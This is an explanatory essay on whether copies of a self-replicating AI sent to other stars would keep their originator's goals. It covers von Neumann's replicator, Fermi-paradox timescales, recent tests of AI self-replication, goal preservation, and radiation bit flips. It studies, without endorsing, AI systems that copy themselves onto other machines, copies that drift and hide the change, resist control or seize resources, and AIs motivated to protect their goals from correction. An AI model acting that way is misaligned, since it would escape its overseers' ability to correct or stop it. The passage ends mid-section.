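# Value drift in self-replicating AI: could copies sent to distant star systems remain identical to the original?

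## What is a self-replicating AI, and what could stay the same in its copies?

A self-replicating AI is an artificial agent that makes working copies of itself, each of which can make further copies. Sometimes it copies only its software, as when a program installs itself on a second computer. In the more ambitious version, the AI copies its hardware too. A spacecraft travels to another star, builds more spacecraft from the rock and metal it finds there, loads each with a copy of its AI and sends them on. Writers on space travel call such a craft a self-replicating probe, or a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician who worked out how a machine could reproduce. Nobody has built one, but they interest astronomers because a handful could in principle reach every star in the galaxy. The originator is the AI that makes and sends out the first copies. The copies will work for thousands of years,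 too far away to supervise, and they may or may not keep pursuing the originator's goals.

### A description with two uses

The scheme comes from von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), a posthumous edition that includes lectures he gave in Illinois in December 1949. He wanted to show that machines, like living things, can reproduce without each generation being simpler than the last. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another needs a complete description of it, plus rules for building it. This suggests that each generation should be simpler than the one that built it.

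He imagined a container full of elementary parts: girders, switches, artificial muscles, tools that weld and cut. A constructor, A, takes a coded description of any machine X and builds X from the parts, using up the description as it goes. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions, whatever they describe. A control unit, C, runs the other two in order. It has B duplicate the description, has A build X from one duplicate, then ties the remaining duplicate to X and cuts the pair loose. None of the three can reproduce alone. But X can be any machine at all, so let X be A, B and C together. Writing φ(X) for the description of X, the process runs:

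(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The parent on the right has passed on its only description. If B makes one more duplicate of the description, the parent keeps one and can replicate again.

Von Neumann's scheme depends on using the description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it as a string of marks. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, calls the second use "uninterpreted". Without it, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. Von Neumann also chose to copy the description rather than the machine for a practical reason. A chain of marks is easy to duplicate link by link, while the parts of a working machine connect in all directions. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, later described a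 version that reproduces in a grid of simulated cells. The biologist Sydney Brenner, in an interview for Web of Stories, described the scheme as part of the history of DNA, which cells also both read and copy. Computers can likewise run an AI's files or duplicate them without running them.

Von Neumann then added a fourth component, D, which can be any equipment that plays no part in reproduction. The description now covers A, B, C and D, so the offspring inherit D as well. A random change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C will make the next generation sterile. If the change is in the part that covers D, the offspring will have an altered component, D′, but will reproduce as well as before and pass D′ on.

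An AI's goals might be part of D. A probe with altered goals could then copy itself as efficiently as one with the original goals, and the copying process would not eliminate it. The comparison is loose, though, because the goals of an AI that decides for itself when and how to replicate also help to control the copying. Some changes to those goals would therefore stop it from replicating.

### Sending copies to the stars

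In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed that a civilisation might contact others by sending a probe instead of a radio signal. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Arbib was the first to suggest in the scientific literature, in 1974, that such probes could replicate themselves.

Hart (1975) published the best-known timescale a year later in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, thinking mainly of ships full of colonists rather than replicating machines. He assumed expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, followed by further expeditions from the colonies they founded. The ships would travel at a tenth of the speed of light, which he thought a fusion rocket could reach if it carried about nine times its own weight in fuel at launch. With no pause between trips, the frontier would cross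 most of the galaxy within 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. Both times are far shorter than the age of the galaxy, about 10 billion years, and Hart concluded that since no extraterrestrials have settled here, there are probably none.

In 1980, Frank Tipler combined this argument with von Neumann's machine. According to the website Centauri Dreams, he saw that the builders need only pay for enough probes to be sure that one copies itself in another solar system, and exploring the rest of the galaxy costs them nothing more. As quoted by Quotewise, he assumed a "self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level", and estimated that with the rockets of his day it could explore the galaxy in less than 300 million years. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, agrees that the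 probe needs a sufficiently capable AI, and adds that its makers would have to constrain it from doing harm. He thinks the hardware is close. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) quotes his claim to have 3D-printed electric motors of a kind that might be made from extraterrestrial material, though a self-replicating factory would require much more than printed motors.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) puts the number of replications at roughly the number of stars, about 100 billion. Each round of copying is a generation, and the chain of generations from the originator to a given copy is a lineage. Any one lineage would be far shorter than 100 billion generations. If distance were no obstacle and every probe made two more, 37 generations would be enough to produce 100 billion probes. But Hart's frontier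 travels some 65,000 light-years, which would take about 3,250 generations in hops of 20 light-years. Hart's figure of 100 stars within 20 light-years is equivalent to about one star per cube of space seven light-years on a side, and hops of seven light-years would raise the number of generations to about 9,300.

Distance also limits what the copies can know about one another. No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes one year to cross each light-year. This light delay is a few years between neighbouring stars, while a reply from the far end of Hart's expansion would arrive 130,000 years after the question was sent.

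### What AI systems can copy today

AI systems have begun to copy their own software, though so far only in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the component skills, such as obtaining computing power. In December 2025 it reported that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI notes that passing every test would not guarantee that a model could carry out the whole process. Other researchers have tested the whole process. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), AI systems had to set up a working replica on a machine to which they already had access. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, freely downloadable models broke into other computers in a test and copied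 themselves there in full, and the copies then did the same. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published experiments with cheap household devices. According to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* in The Straits Times, small models could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence, while stronger ones completed it in simplified tests. Anthropic's rough projection is that small models could complete the sequence by the end of 2026, but Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* quotes its researchers as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech objected that "self-replicating" was somewhat of a misnomer, partly because the experimenters had split a model across devices. A full copy of this kind transfers the file of weights,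 the stored numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its input. Barring errors in the transfer, the copy therefore starts with the same weights as its parent.

### Four ways of being the same

Identical weights at the start still leave open most of what an originator would care about. Suppose an AI near the Sun has the goal of mapping every planet within reach, and sends a copy to a star 4.2 light-years away, about the distance of the Sun's nearest neighbour. At a tenth of light speed the copy arrives after 42 years. It might then be the same as the originator in any of these respects:

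- Same program or weights: the stored files match bit for bit.
- Same state: everything the two systems hold at a given moment matches, which means the program or weights together with the memory of what has happened.
- Same behaviour on the same input: if both receive the same message or the same camera image, they respond alike.
- Same goal: both are trying to bring about the same thing, here a map of the planets.

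State is the first thing to differ between the originator and its copy. It is identical at the instant of copying but diverges as soon as the two have different experiences. A copy that stays on during the voyage collects 42 years of dust counts and star sightings, while the originator collects different data. Switching the copy off for the trip would preserve its state, but the originator's would still change.

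The weights can stay the same through this, because a neural network can run and store memories without altering them. Two systems with the same weights can still behave differently. If asked which star is nearest, the original and a distant copy should give different answers. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that in Anthropic's experiments, one small model's success rate at setting itself up on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed notes to the next. The later generations had the same weights but did better because they started with different memories.

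An AI may also be able to change its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which a model edited some of its weights and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The result covers one family of models, and the newspaper found no independent replication. A probe with this ability could arrive with the same weights as the originator and have different ones within a day, even without damage or copying errors.

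Conversely, the copy might rewrite its program for a different kind of chip and still give the same outputs, so its behaviour would match the original's even though its files would not. Identical states guarantee identical behaviour only if the computation is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always produce the same output. Real computers are not always deterministic.

Goals are the hardest to check, since nobody can read them from a file the way they can compare weights. Suppose the copy has come to care only about its own growth. It still needs to know where the planets are, so if the originator asks for a survey, it sends back a good one. The two systems respond alike to this request, and perhaps to the next hundred, while pursuing different goals. If they responded alike in every possible situation, it would be hard to say how their goals differed, but no one can test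 every situation, especially when each answer arrives 8.4 years after the question.

Conversely, the goal can stay the same when everything else has changed. A copy can have new software, four decades of its own memories and methods the originator never thought of, and still aim to map planets.

Systems in identical states can still have different goals if those goals refer to whoever holds them. Philosophers call such goals agent-relative. For example, two perfect duplicates with the goal "that I survive" have different aims as soon as both exist, because each aims for a different machine to survive. Duplicates with the goal "that the planets are mapped" aim for the same outcome, since that goal doesn't refer to its holder.

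### Value drift

Value drift here means a change in an agent's goals, over time or from copy to copy, that the originator would not endorse.

A copy's values have drifted if it can see planets and has the instruments to map them, but puts its effort into making more copies of itself because that has become its goal. A breakdown is not value drift. If the copy's telescope jams and no map ever arrives, the copy has failed at the original goal without acquiring a new one. A change in behavior is not drift either if the copy's surroundings explain it. For example, if the star has no planets, the copy might spend thirty years building a larger telescope to look at other systems. The originator never did this, but the copy is doing it for the originator's reasons.

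The three cases can look the same from a distance because no map comes back in any of them. A copy that has failed will accept a repair and return to work, and one that is adapting will start mapping when planets come within reach. A copy that has drifted will do these things only if they serve its new goal.

The clause about endorsement allows for changes of goal that the originator would consider improvements. For example, the copy might discover a class of object that nobody had thought of when the originator drew up its list of planets, and revise the list in a way the originator would accept given the same evidence. The originator has also been running for those 42 years and may have changed, so the sensible standard is the originator as it was when it sent the copy out. Otherwise, if the originator had drifted, a copy that had kept to its task would be counted as the one that had changed.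 The same standard has to apply to every later generation, because each might approve of the slight changes in its own offspring, and the three-thousandth could still end up with a goal so different that the originator would have refused to launch a copy with it.

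## Why would it matter if distant copies came to want different things?

Suppose an AI near the Sun wants planets mapped and is choosing a goal for the copy it is about to launch. It compares the options by how many planets would end up mapped. A copy that wants to map planets will probably map more of them than one that wants only to grow, so the original has a reason to give the copy the same goal as itself and to stop that goal from changing later.

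The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI this kind of reason to protect that goal, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has since made a similar case. Protecting a goal is a good way to achieve it, whether the goal is to map planets or to make paperclips. The AI therefore doesn't need to be fond of its goal, or programmed to defend it, to have a reason to protect it.

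Other reasons can outweigh this one. Protection uses resources. If an originator could launch either a thousand ordinary probes or nine hundred heavily guarded ones, it might do better with the thousand, if fewer than a hundred drifted and those did no harm. An agent might also agree to change its goal as part of a bargain. The argument is also weaker for agent-relative goals, since an AI that wants only its own survival gains nothing from a copy that wants only to preserve itself.

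Some futurists expect the problem to be solved before any probe leaves. Palladium's *god hates singletons* (2023) describes their idea of a "singleton", a single power that dominates the world and is secure and error-correcting enough to stay dominant. It would then fill the galaxy with "perfect copies of itself". If the copies were imperfect, the singleton would have to deal with them across interstellar distances.

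### Why a distant copy is hard to govern

Suppose the copy 4.2 light-years away gives up mapping. If it announces this at once, the originator hears 4.2 years later, and a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed needs another 42 years to get there. By then the copy has had 46 years to prepare, with the material of a whole planetary system and machinery designed for building factories. At 20 light-years it would have 220 years, and at either distance it would have longer if it hid the change.

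Sending the ship would also take a lot of energy. In a letter printed in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), a collection of replies to Tipler, the astronomer Frank Drake guessed that a probe able to land and start mining would weigh at least hundreds of tons. He put the energy needed to send it at a tenth of light speed at about 10²² joules, as much as the United States then produced in a century. Drake was arguing that nobody would launch such a probe, and an AI with the output of several stars would have far more energy available than the United States did in 1981. But the defender still has the advantage, because it can build its weapons on the spot, while an attacker has to move every ton across interstellar space and then slow it down. Slowing down would probably also give off enough heat and light to reveal the attack.

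*Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, a forum post written for the consultancy Arb Research, argues that a government in the Solar System could not control colonies for long beyond the closest handful of stars, at most. It calls this the "Impossibility of Interstellar Governance". The government could choose colonists with the right values, but it is unclear how long those values would last.

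The risk grows with the number of colonies. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) argues that with perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent actors, someone will almost inevitably cause a disaster that could destroy a galactic civilisation, unless a very effective government prevents it. Self-replicating machines are among the dangers it considers. The same reasoning applies to drift if a single drifted copy can do serious damage. If each of 100,000 copies has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of drifting, the chance that at least one drifts is about 63%. But copies of one design may not be independent. If they share a flaw, they might all keep the original's values for a long time and then all drift in the same circumstances.

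The originator therefore has its own alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Human developers can retrain or switch off a model that turns out badly, as long as they control the computers it runs on. But the originator has to get the goal right before launch, or build copies that can correct themselves and one another.

### Would identical copies cooperate?

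People debating the problem online have suggested that the AI could solve it by sending exact copies of itself. Each copy could work out what the others would do by asking what it would do in their place, without waiting years for a message. They disagree about how much this would achieve. Some think every star would in effect be sovereign, because a copy that chose to rebel could hold out against almost any attack. Others think copies would rarely rebel, because even those that had changed a little would be similar enough to predict one another and bargain their way back to agreement.

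If all the copies want the planets mapped, they have little to bargain about. They may disagree about the facts or duplicate one another's work, but none of them loses when another succeeds, and they can divide the work more easily because they can predict each other. Serious conflict requires different goals, either because one copy has drifted or because the goals are agent-relative, meaning that each copy wants something for itself.

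So take two exact copies, each of which wants its own survey to be as large as possible. Between their stars lies a third, with material that both could use. Each must decide whether to share the material or try to seize it all, before it can hear what the other has decided. Their gains, in arbitrary units, are:

| | Second copy shares | Second copy seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **First copy shares** | 3 each | first gets 0, second gets 5 |
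| **First copy seizes** | first gets 5, second gets 0 | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The first copy gains more by seizing, whatever the second does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the second shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the second seizes. The second copy can reason the same way, so both seize and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had shared.

Now suppose the two copies are in identical states, receive identical inputs and compute deterministically. They must then make the same choice, so they get 3 each if they share or 1 each if they seize, and sharing is better. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* credits Douglas Hofstadter with this idea and its name, superrationality. Decision theorists disagree about it. Those who judge an action only by its effects will say that seizing still gains more, because one copy's choice has no effect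 on the other's. Defenders of superrationality answer that two copies who follow this advice will get 1 each.

The copies won't stay identical for long, so the originator needs to know how similar they must be to cooperate. Let *p* be the probability that the second copy makes the same choice as the first, whichever choice that is. If the first copy shares, it gets 3 when the second matches it and 0 otherwise, an average of 3*p*. If it seizes, it gets 1 when the second matches it and 5 otherwise, an average of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Sharing is better when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, which requires *p* to be above 5/7, or about 71%. On these numbers, fairly similar copies would still cooperate.

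The threshold rises with the reward for betrayal. If the copy that seized the third star could use it to overrun the other and gain 50 instead of 5, *p* would have to be above 50/52, or about 96%. *p* measures agreement on this one decision, so two copies might agree on 99% of questions about telescopes and still differ over whether to betray each other. Their situations will also differ. The older copy might have more factories, for instance, and so more to gain from a fight.

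Drift also makes it harder for the originator to predict a copy than for the copy to predict the originator. An originator that predicts a copy by asking what it would do itself assumes the copy hasn't changed, so it will be most wrong about the copies that have changed most. A drifted copy doesn't have to make the same mistake, since it may remember what it used to want and it knows what the originator expects of it.

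Even so, cooperation could survive some drift. Oesterheld's proposal is meant for agents whose values may differ, as long as they make decisions in similar ways. Each takes the other's values into account because doing so makes it more likely that the other will do the same. A copy that had come to want only growth could still agree with a mapper to divide the stars between them. The mapper would end up with fewer planets than if the copy had stayed faithful, but probably more than if they had fought.

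A reader replying to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thought Stone was too pessimistic, partly because civilisations could defend themselves against hostile probes. The reader was most uncertain about how far "acausal trade", meaning cooperation between parties that can predict each other but not communicate, could make up for the distances. Such trade changes what the parties do for each other, but not their goals. It can limit the damage from drift, but it can't be expected to bring a drifted copy back to the original goal.

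### Should the originator send copies at all?

An originator that can't control or trust its copies could choose not to send any. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that any prudent civilisation would make that choice. According to Wiley's summary, they feared that a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out their makers' world, or to escape every limit on their reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

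Sagan and Newman were answering Tipler, who had concluded from the absence of probes that there are no other civilisations. According to Centauri Dreams, they reached their result by assuming a much higher rate of replication than he did. Their explanation also requires every civilisation to be prudent, because one careless builder could fill the galaxy. An originator deciding for itself can ignore that difficulty and consider only how likely a dangerous mutation is and how much harm it would do.

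Tipler had already conceded the danger in the paper they were criticising. He argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, and could build in restrictions that would cause any mutant to be stillborn. In von Neumann's scheme, offspring would inherit a change to component D, but these restrictions would make even that change fatal. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file is corrupted. This works for files that are supposed to stay the same, but it is less help with a memory that is supposed to change or a goal that shifts as the copy learns, which would need other kinds of check.

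Some of Tipler's other readers doubted that any safeguard would last. A Science Frontiers digest of the letters to Physics Today lists space radiation among the things that might alter the machines' programs and objectives. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, writing in Physics Today, expected that whatever stopped the machines from cannibalising one another would eventually break down. They argued from the second law of thermodynamics that an infallible system would need infinite energy. But the originator doesn't need an infallible system. If it plans 10¹¹ replications and will accept a 1% chance that any of them goes wrong, it needs a failure rate of about 1 in 10¹³ per replication. That rate is demanding, but the Nadjs' argument doesn't show that it is out of reach.

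### Are probes safer than cells?

Wiley thinks a very low failure rate is realistic because the human body already achieves one. A body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of replications needed to explore the galaxy, and many people never get cancer. If we assume that four in ten people do, there is one cancer for every 2.5 × 10¹⁶ divisions. At the same rate, 10¹¹ probe replications would have about a 4 in a million chance of producing a runaway. Wiley expects deliberate engineering to do better than evolution.

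The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the body's failure rate for a machine that nobody has built. Animals evolved their defences against cancer over hundreds of millions of years, as those with worse defences died of it and left fewer offspring. The builders of the first galactic probes would have no such record of failures to learn from.

Some of the body's defences would also be hard for probes to adopt. A biologist commenting at Centauri Dreams noted that most cells can double only about 40 times, which limits how far a faulty one can spread. If probes had the same limit and made hops of 20 light-years, they would stop after 800 light-years. Probes would need about 3,250 generations to cross Hart's galaxy, and a limit that high would do little to contain a mutant.

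Wiley's comparison also counts only acts of copying. If a probe's goals can change while it is running, its years of operation matter too. A body has roughly 30 trillion cells, which over 80 years makes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ cell-years. A hundred billion probes running for 100,000 years each make 10¹⁶ probe-years, about four times as many. By this count the probes have more opportunities to go wrong than the body. This count assumes that a year is as risky for a probe as for a cell, which there is no particular reason to believe, but Wiley's assumption that copying a probe is as risky as dividing a cell is no better supported.

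Cancer, in which a cell multiplies when it shouldn't, is only one kind of failure. Sagan and Newman worried about something similar in probes. But a probe that stops mapping planets and keeps copying itself at the normal rate has drifted too, and someone who only counted runaway probes would miss it.

Wiley argues that if we cannot imagine brilliant and wise humans turning the galaxy into copies of themselves as they explore it, we should not expect this "cancer scenario" from probes that are at least as intelligent. The argument seems plausible, but it is easy to imagine the explorers' descendants, a thousand years and several stars later, wanting things the first explorers would have hated. So intelligence might protect probes from runaway copying but do little to prevent value drift.

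### A ban on leaving

The economist Robin Hanson thinks fear of drift could keep a whole civilisation at home. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* imagines a strong world government, a few centuries from now, that manages economic competition, overpopulation and value drift. Independent colonies could undo this. The government could try to control them, but every request for approval would take years to cross space, and colonists could not take part in decisions as equals without slowing the whole process down. One lineage that escaped control and kept expanding could cancel out every success elsewhere, and each new colony would add another chance of that happening. The government might find it easier to ban interstellar colonies altogether.

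Hanson returns to the idea in *Our Likely Future Filter*. In one of his scenarios for Earth's civilisation, expeditions leave under such heavy and permanent constraints that their descendants can never contest control of Earth. An originator wants something close to this from its copies. Hanson finds the scenario pretty unlikely because "it seems crazy hard", and he considers a lasting ban the bigger obstacle to settling the galaxy. But he is thinking of governments and societies, and an AI that can duplicate its own files has a means of control that no government has had over its colonists.

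If the originator sends no copies, the planets of other stars go unmapped. Suppose a faithful copy adds 1 unit to the originator's goal and a drifted copy subtracts *h* units. Ignoring the resources used in the launch, sending a copy is worthwhile if its chance of staying faithful is greater than *h*/(1 + *h*). If a drifted copy merely wastes its star, *h* is zero and any chance is enough, because that star would have gone unmapped anyway. If a drifted copy does as much harm as a faithful one does good, the chance has to be above one half. If it can come back and ruin the work at a hundred other stars, the chance has to be above 99%. A cautious originator would therefore want to know how much harm a drifted copy could do, as well as how often copies drift.

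*Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System* proposes a compromise in which a government sends machines to harvest other stars and ship the proceeds home, without founding any settlements. Shipping would waste some of the resources, but the government would decide how to use the rest. According to the post, either the machines must be unable to set up a self-sufficient settlement, or the government must be able to trust them not to. The post also says that self-replication would make the scheme especially attractive, but a machine that can build mines, launchers and copies of itself already has most of what a settlement needs. The government would then have to rely on trust, which it lacked to begin with. A commenter added that governments would have less reason to avoid settlements if values could be locked in permanently, and the author agreed.

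### Could divergence be a good thing?

Hanson sees benefits in letting colonies diverge. He thinks the world's cultures are merging into one that is becoming less adaptive, and that a galaxy of varied colonies would restart healthy cultural evolution. The drawback is that Earth might soon have to defend itself against strange and powerful descendants of the colonists.

Variety among probes might make drift less dangerous. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* describes how ecosystems keep many species going at once because when one becomes dominant, others specialise in countering it and it loses its advantage. If something similar happened among probes, a drifted lineage would find it hard to take over everything. But probes separated by years of light delay might not put constant pressure on one another, as species in an ecosystem do.

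Another argument for divergence is that the original goal may be bad. Suppose an ancient people valued human sacrifice to a rain god. Most people today would be glad that it couldn't fix its values forever. If the ancients valued sacrifice only as a way of getting rain, better evidence about the weather could have changed their minds. They would have endorsed that change, so it would not count as value drift. But if they valued sacrifice for its own sake, their descendants drifted from the ancients' values by rejecting it, and by modern standards that was an improvement.

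The originator can't, by definition, welcome value drift, but humans who had to live with the AI might. If its goal were harmful to them, perfect copying would preserve the harm in every generation and at every star. Drift would allow the goal to change, but only a small fraction of the goals an AI could drift into would be good for people. A lineage that stopped wanting paperclips might start making something else that was no better for them.

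## What could a cosmic ray do to an AI's objectives?

An AI stores its goals as bits in memory, and a single subatomic particle can change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, an error engineers call a bit flip. Most flips would not affect a copy's goals, but a few could change them completely, depending on which bit flips and how the AI represents its goals.

### How a particle flips a bit

A memory chip holds each bit as a small electric charge or as the state of a few transistors. A fast charged particle passing through the chip knocks electrons loose along its path, and if a memory cell picks up enough of this stray charge, its bit flips. The chip is unharmed, and writing the correct value back removes the error. Such particles can also come from inside the chip, where shielding around a probe would not stop them. In 1979 Timothy May and Murray Woods traced random errors in an Intel memory chip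 to tiny amounts of uranium and thorium in its materials.

Radiation also does cumulative damage that rewriting the memory can't repair. Over the years, it traps charge in the chip's insulating layers, and the transistors work less and less well until they fail. *Space AI* (2025) describes tests in which a small Nvidia computer kept running under a moderate dose but performed worse.

A single particle can sometimes destroy a device, but a dead device can't give a copy a new goal. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports that one of four solid-state drives failed permanently when The Aerospace Corporation tested them in a proton beam. For one of the better drives, the paper estimates a 10% chance of permanent failure within two years in low orbit. If the same rate held on a 42-year trip to the nearest star, only about one drive in eight would survive.

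### Between the stars

The atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field stop most cosmic rays, the fast charged particles that arrive from the rest of the galaxy, before they reach the ground. A satellite in low orbit is above the atmosphere but still has some of the magnetic protection. The particles and magnetic field streaming out from the Sun also hold back the slower cosmic rays. *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft* (2022) notes that measurements near the Earth show a distinct drop in cosmic rays with energies below a billion electronvolts.

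A ship between the stars has none of this protection. When the Voyager 1 spacecraft left the Sun's influence on 25 August 2012, the intensity of cosmic-ray electrons rose by 30–50% in a day, according to *At Voyager 1 Starting on about August 25, 2012* (2012). *Voyager 1 Measurements Beyond the Heliopause* (2017) reports that the intensity of the slower carbon and oxygen nuclei was about four times higher in interstellar space than near the Earth in 2009, even though the Sun was then blocking fewer cosmic rays than at any other time on record.

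Bit flips would not necessarily increase fourfold, because the slower particles are also the easiest to stop and a ship can carry shielding. The ship also leaves behind the protons trapped by Earth's magnetic field, which account for part of the radiation in orbit. It will run into interstellar gas, but at a tenth of the speed of light each hydrogen nucleus hits it with only about 5 million electronvolts, and a millimetre of aluminium is enough to stop the nucleus.

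### Radiation tests of AI chips

Companies that want to build data centres in orbit have started to test how well AI chips would work there. Starcloud, a start-up, launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025, and its chief executive told IEEE Spectrum that the chip was about 100 times more powerful than any graphics chip previously in orbit. The same month, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) published tests for Google's Project Suncatcher in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. They put one of Google's Trillium AI chips and its host server in a proton beam while the chip ran a language-model workload and other tests.

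The chip tolerated more radiation than it would accumulate on a five-year mission in low orbit. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, the researchers expect a dose of about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in total. The chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rad, and everything else worked up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose they tried. But at the same rate, the memory would reach 2,000 rad after about 13 years, and the chip would accumulate 75,000 rad over 500 years.

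Single strikes caused more trouble. The chip silently produced a wrong result about once every 17 rad of radiation, which in orbit would be about nine times a year. The researchers thought this was probably acceptable for a model that is only answering requests, but were less sure about one in training. A strike of this kind usually spoils only the calculation under way, whereas a flip in a stored weight affects every calculation that uses the weight until something corrects it.

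*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports an error that persisted in this way. The researchers irradiated a small computer as it repeatedly sorted the same ten pictures into classes such as "dog" and "ship". In one run it got the first 61 answers right and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the pictures showed a bird. The answers came at the usual speed, and the system log, a memory test and the power readings all looked normal. The error was still there when a scheduled reload ended the run. The computer's main memory had no error correction, but the researchers could not tell which component the protons had hit.

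Newer chips may be more vulnerable. Benjamin Lee of the University of Pennsylvania explains in Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* that smaller transistors use less charge to represent a 1, so a particle can flip a bit by disturbing less charge. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that chips generally became less sensitive as they shrank, but that this trend has ended with the most recent generations. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs*, Nvidia has designed a system for SpaceX's orbiting data centres with "single-event upset recovery", or recovery from bit flips.

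Builders can also buy chips designed to resist radiation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for data centres in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. An originator might still use them, since a copy has little need for a fast chip during centuries in transit.

### Flips on one voyage

Suppose a copy has a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, and travels for 500 years, which at a tenth of light speed would take it 50 light-years. Assume a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, which is a figure for memory on Earth. With no error correction, the number of flips would be:

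10¹² weights × 16 bits × 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day × 182,500 days ≈ 4 × 10⁷

This is about 240 flips a day and 44 million over the voyage, or one for every 365,000 bits.

The rate in space would be higher. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) gives 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ flips per bit per day for one commercial memory chip in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up. That is about 300 times the Earth figure, and would mean about 14 billion flips over the voyage. The comparison is rough because AI weights are usually held in a different type of memory. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey, lists shielding, operating voltage and chip design among the factors that affect the rate. Nobody has measured the rate for an AI chip in interstellar space. A real probe would store extra bits alongside the data and use them to correct nearly all of these flips as they happened.

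### Where the flip lands

The effect of a flip depends on which part of a number it hits. Many AI systems store their weights in a format called bfloat16, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and seven for the fraction (its finer digits). For a weight of 0.5:

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
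| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping any of the other six exponent bits would shrink the weight to 0.125 or less. A network can tolerate most of these changes because each output depends on many weights, but a weight of 10³⁸ would overwhelm everything added to it.

Researchers study this by flipping bits on purpose. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes a tool that flips chosen bits inside a graphics chip while a language model is running. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tried different bit positions in Phi, a small language model, as it answered yes-or-no questions. The model used float16, a format similar to bfloat16 but with a smaller exponent. When the flip hit the top exponent bit, accuracy was 62.79%, about the score for always answering yes. For flips anywhere else, it was between 80.46% and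 92.89%. Of the formats in the study, bfloat16 was the worst at recovering from errors because its exponent is so large. The same flip that turns 0.5 into 10³⁸ in bfloat16 turns it into only 32,768 in float16.

At the Earth rate, about 15 of the copy's 240 daily flips would hit a top exponent bit. Nearly all weights are small enough for that bit to be 0, so the flip would make them enormous. Without correction, the copy would probably be producing nonsense within days of launch, long before its goals changed in any subtle way. It could catch these errors with little computation, though, by checking for impossibly large weights and setting them to zero.

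Reversed signs are harder to spot, because a weight of −0.5 looks as normal as one of 0.5. About 2.7 million of the 44 million flips would reverse a sign. If these flips are scattered at random and affect a fraction *p* of the weights, each layer's output changes by roughly 2√*p* of its usual size. Here *p* is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the change is about 0.3%, similar to the rounding error in bfloat16. At the geostationary rate, the change would be about 6%, and the copy might well start to make mistakes.

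### Silent errors on the ground

Hardware can also give a wrong result without any sign of an error when no cosmic ray is involved. Engineers call this silent data corruption. It is rare in any one machine, but the problem grows with the number of machines. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek have all drawn attention to it in the training of large models, and that these errors can get past the hardware's error correction.

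*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that such corruption usually comes from a hidden defect in a chip. The defect may cause errors only under certain conditions, or only after prolonged stress. Such defects would have plenty of time to appear in a probe that runs for centuries. Protecting the probe's memory wouldn't be enough, because errors can arise in the calculation itself. *ReaLM* (2025) assumes that error correction will deal with memory errors, and studies how language models cope with errors in computation.

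### A new goal or a broken machine?

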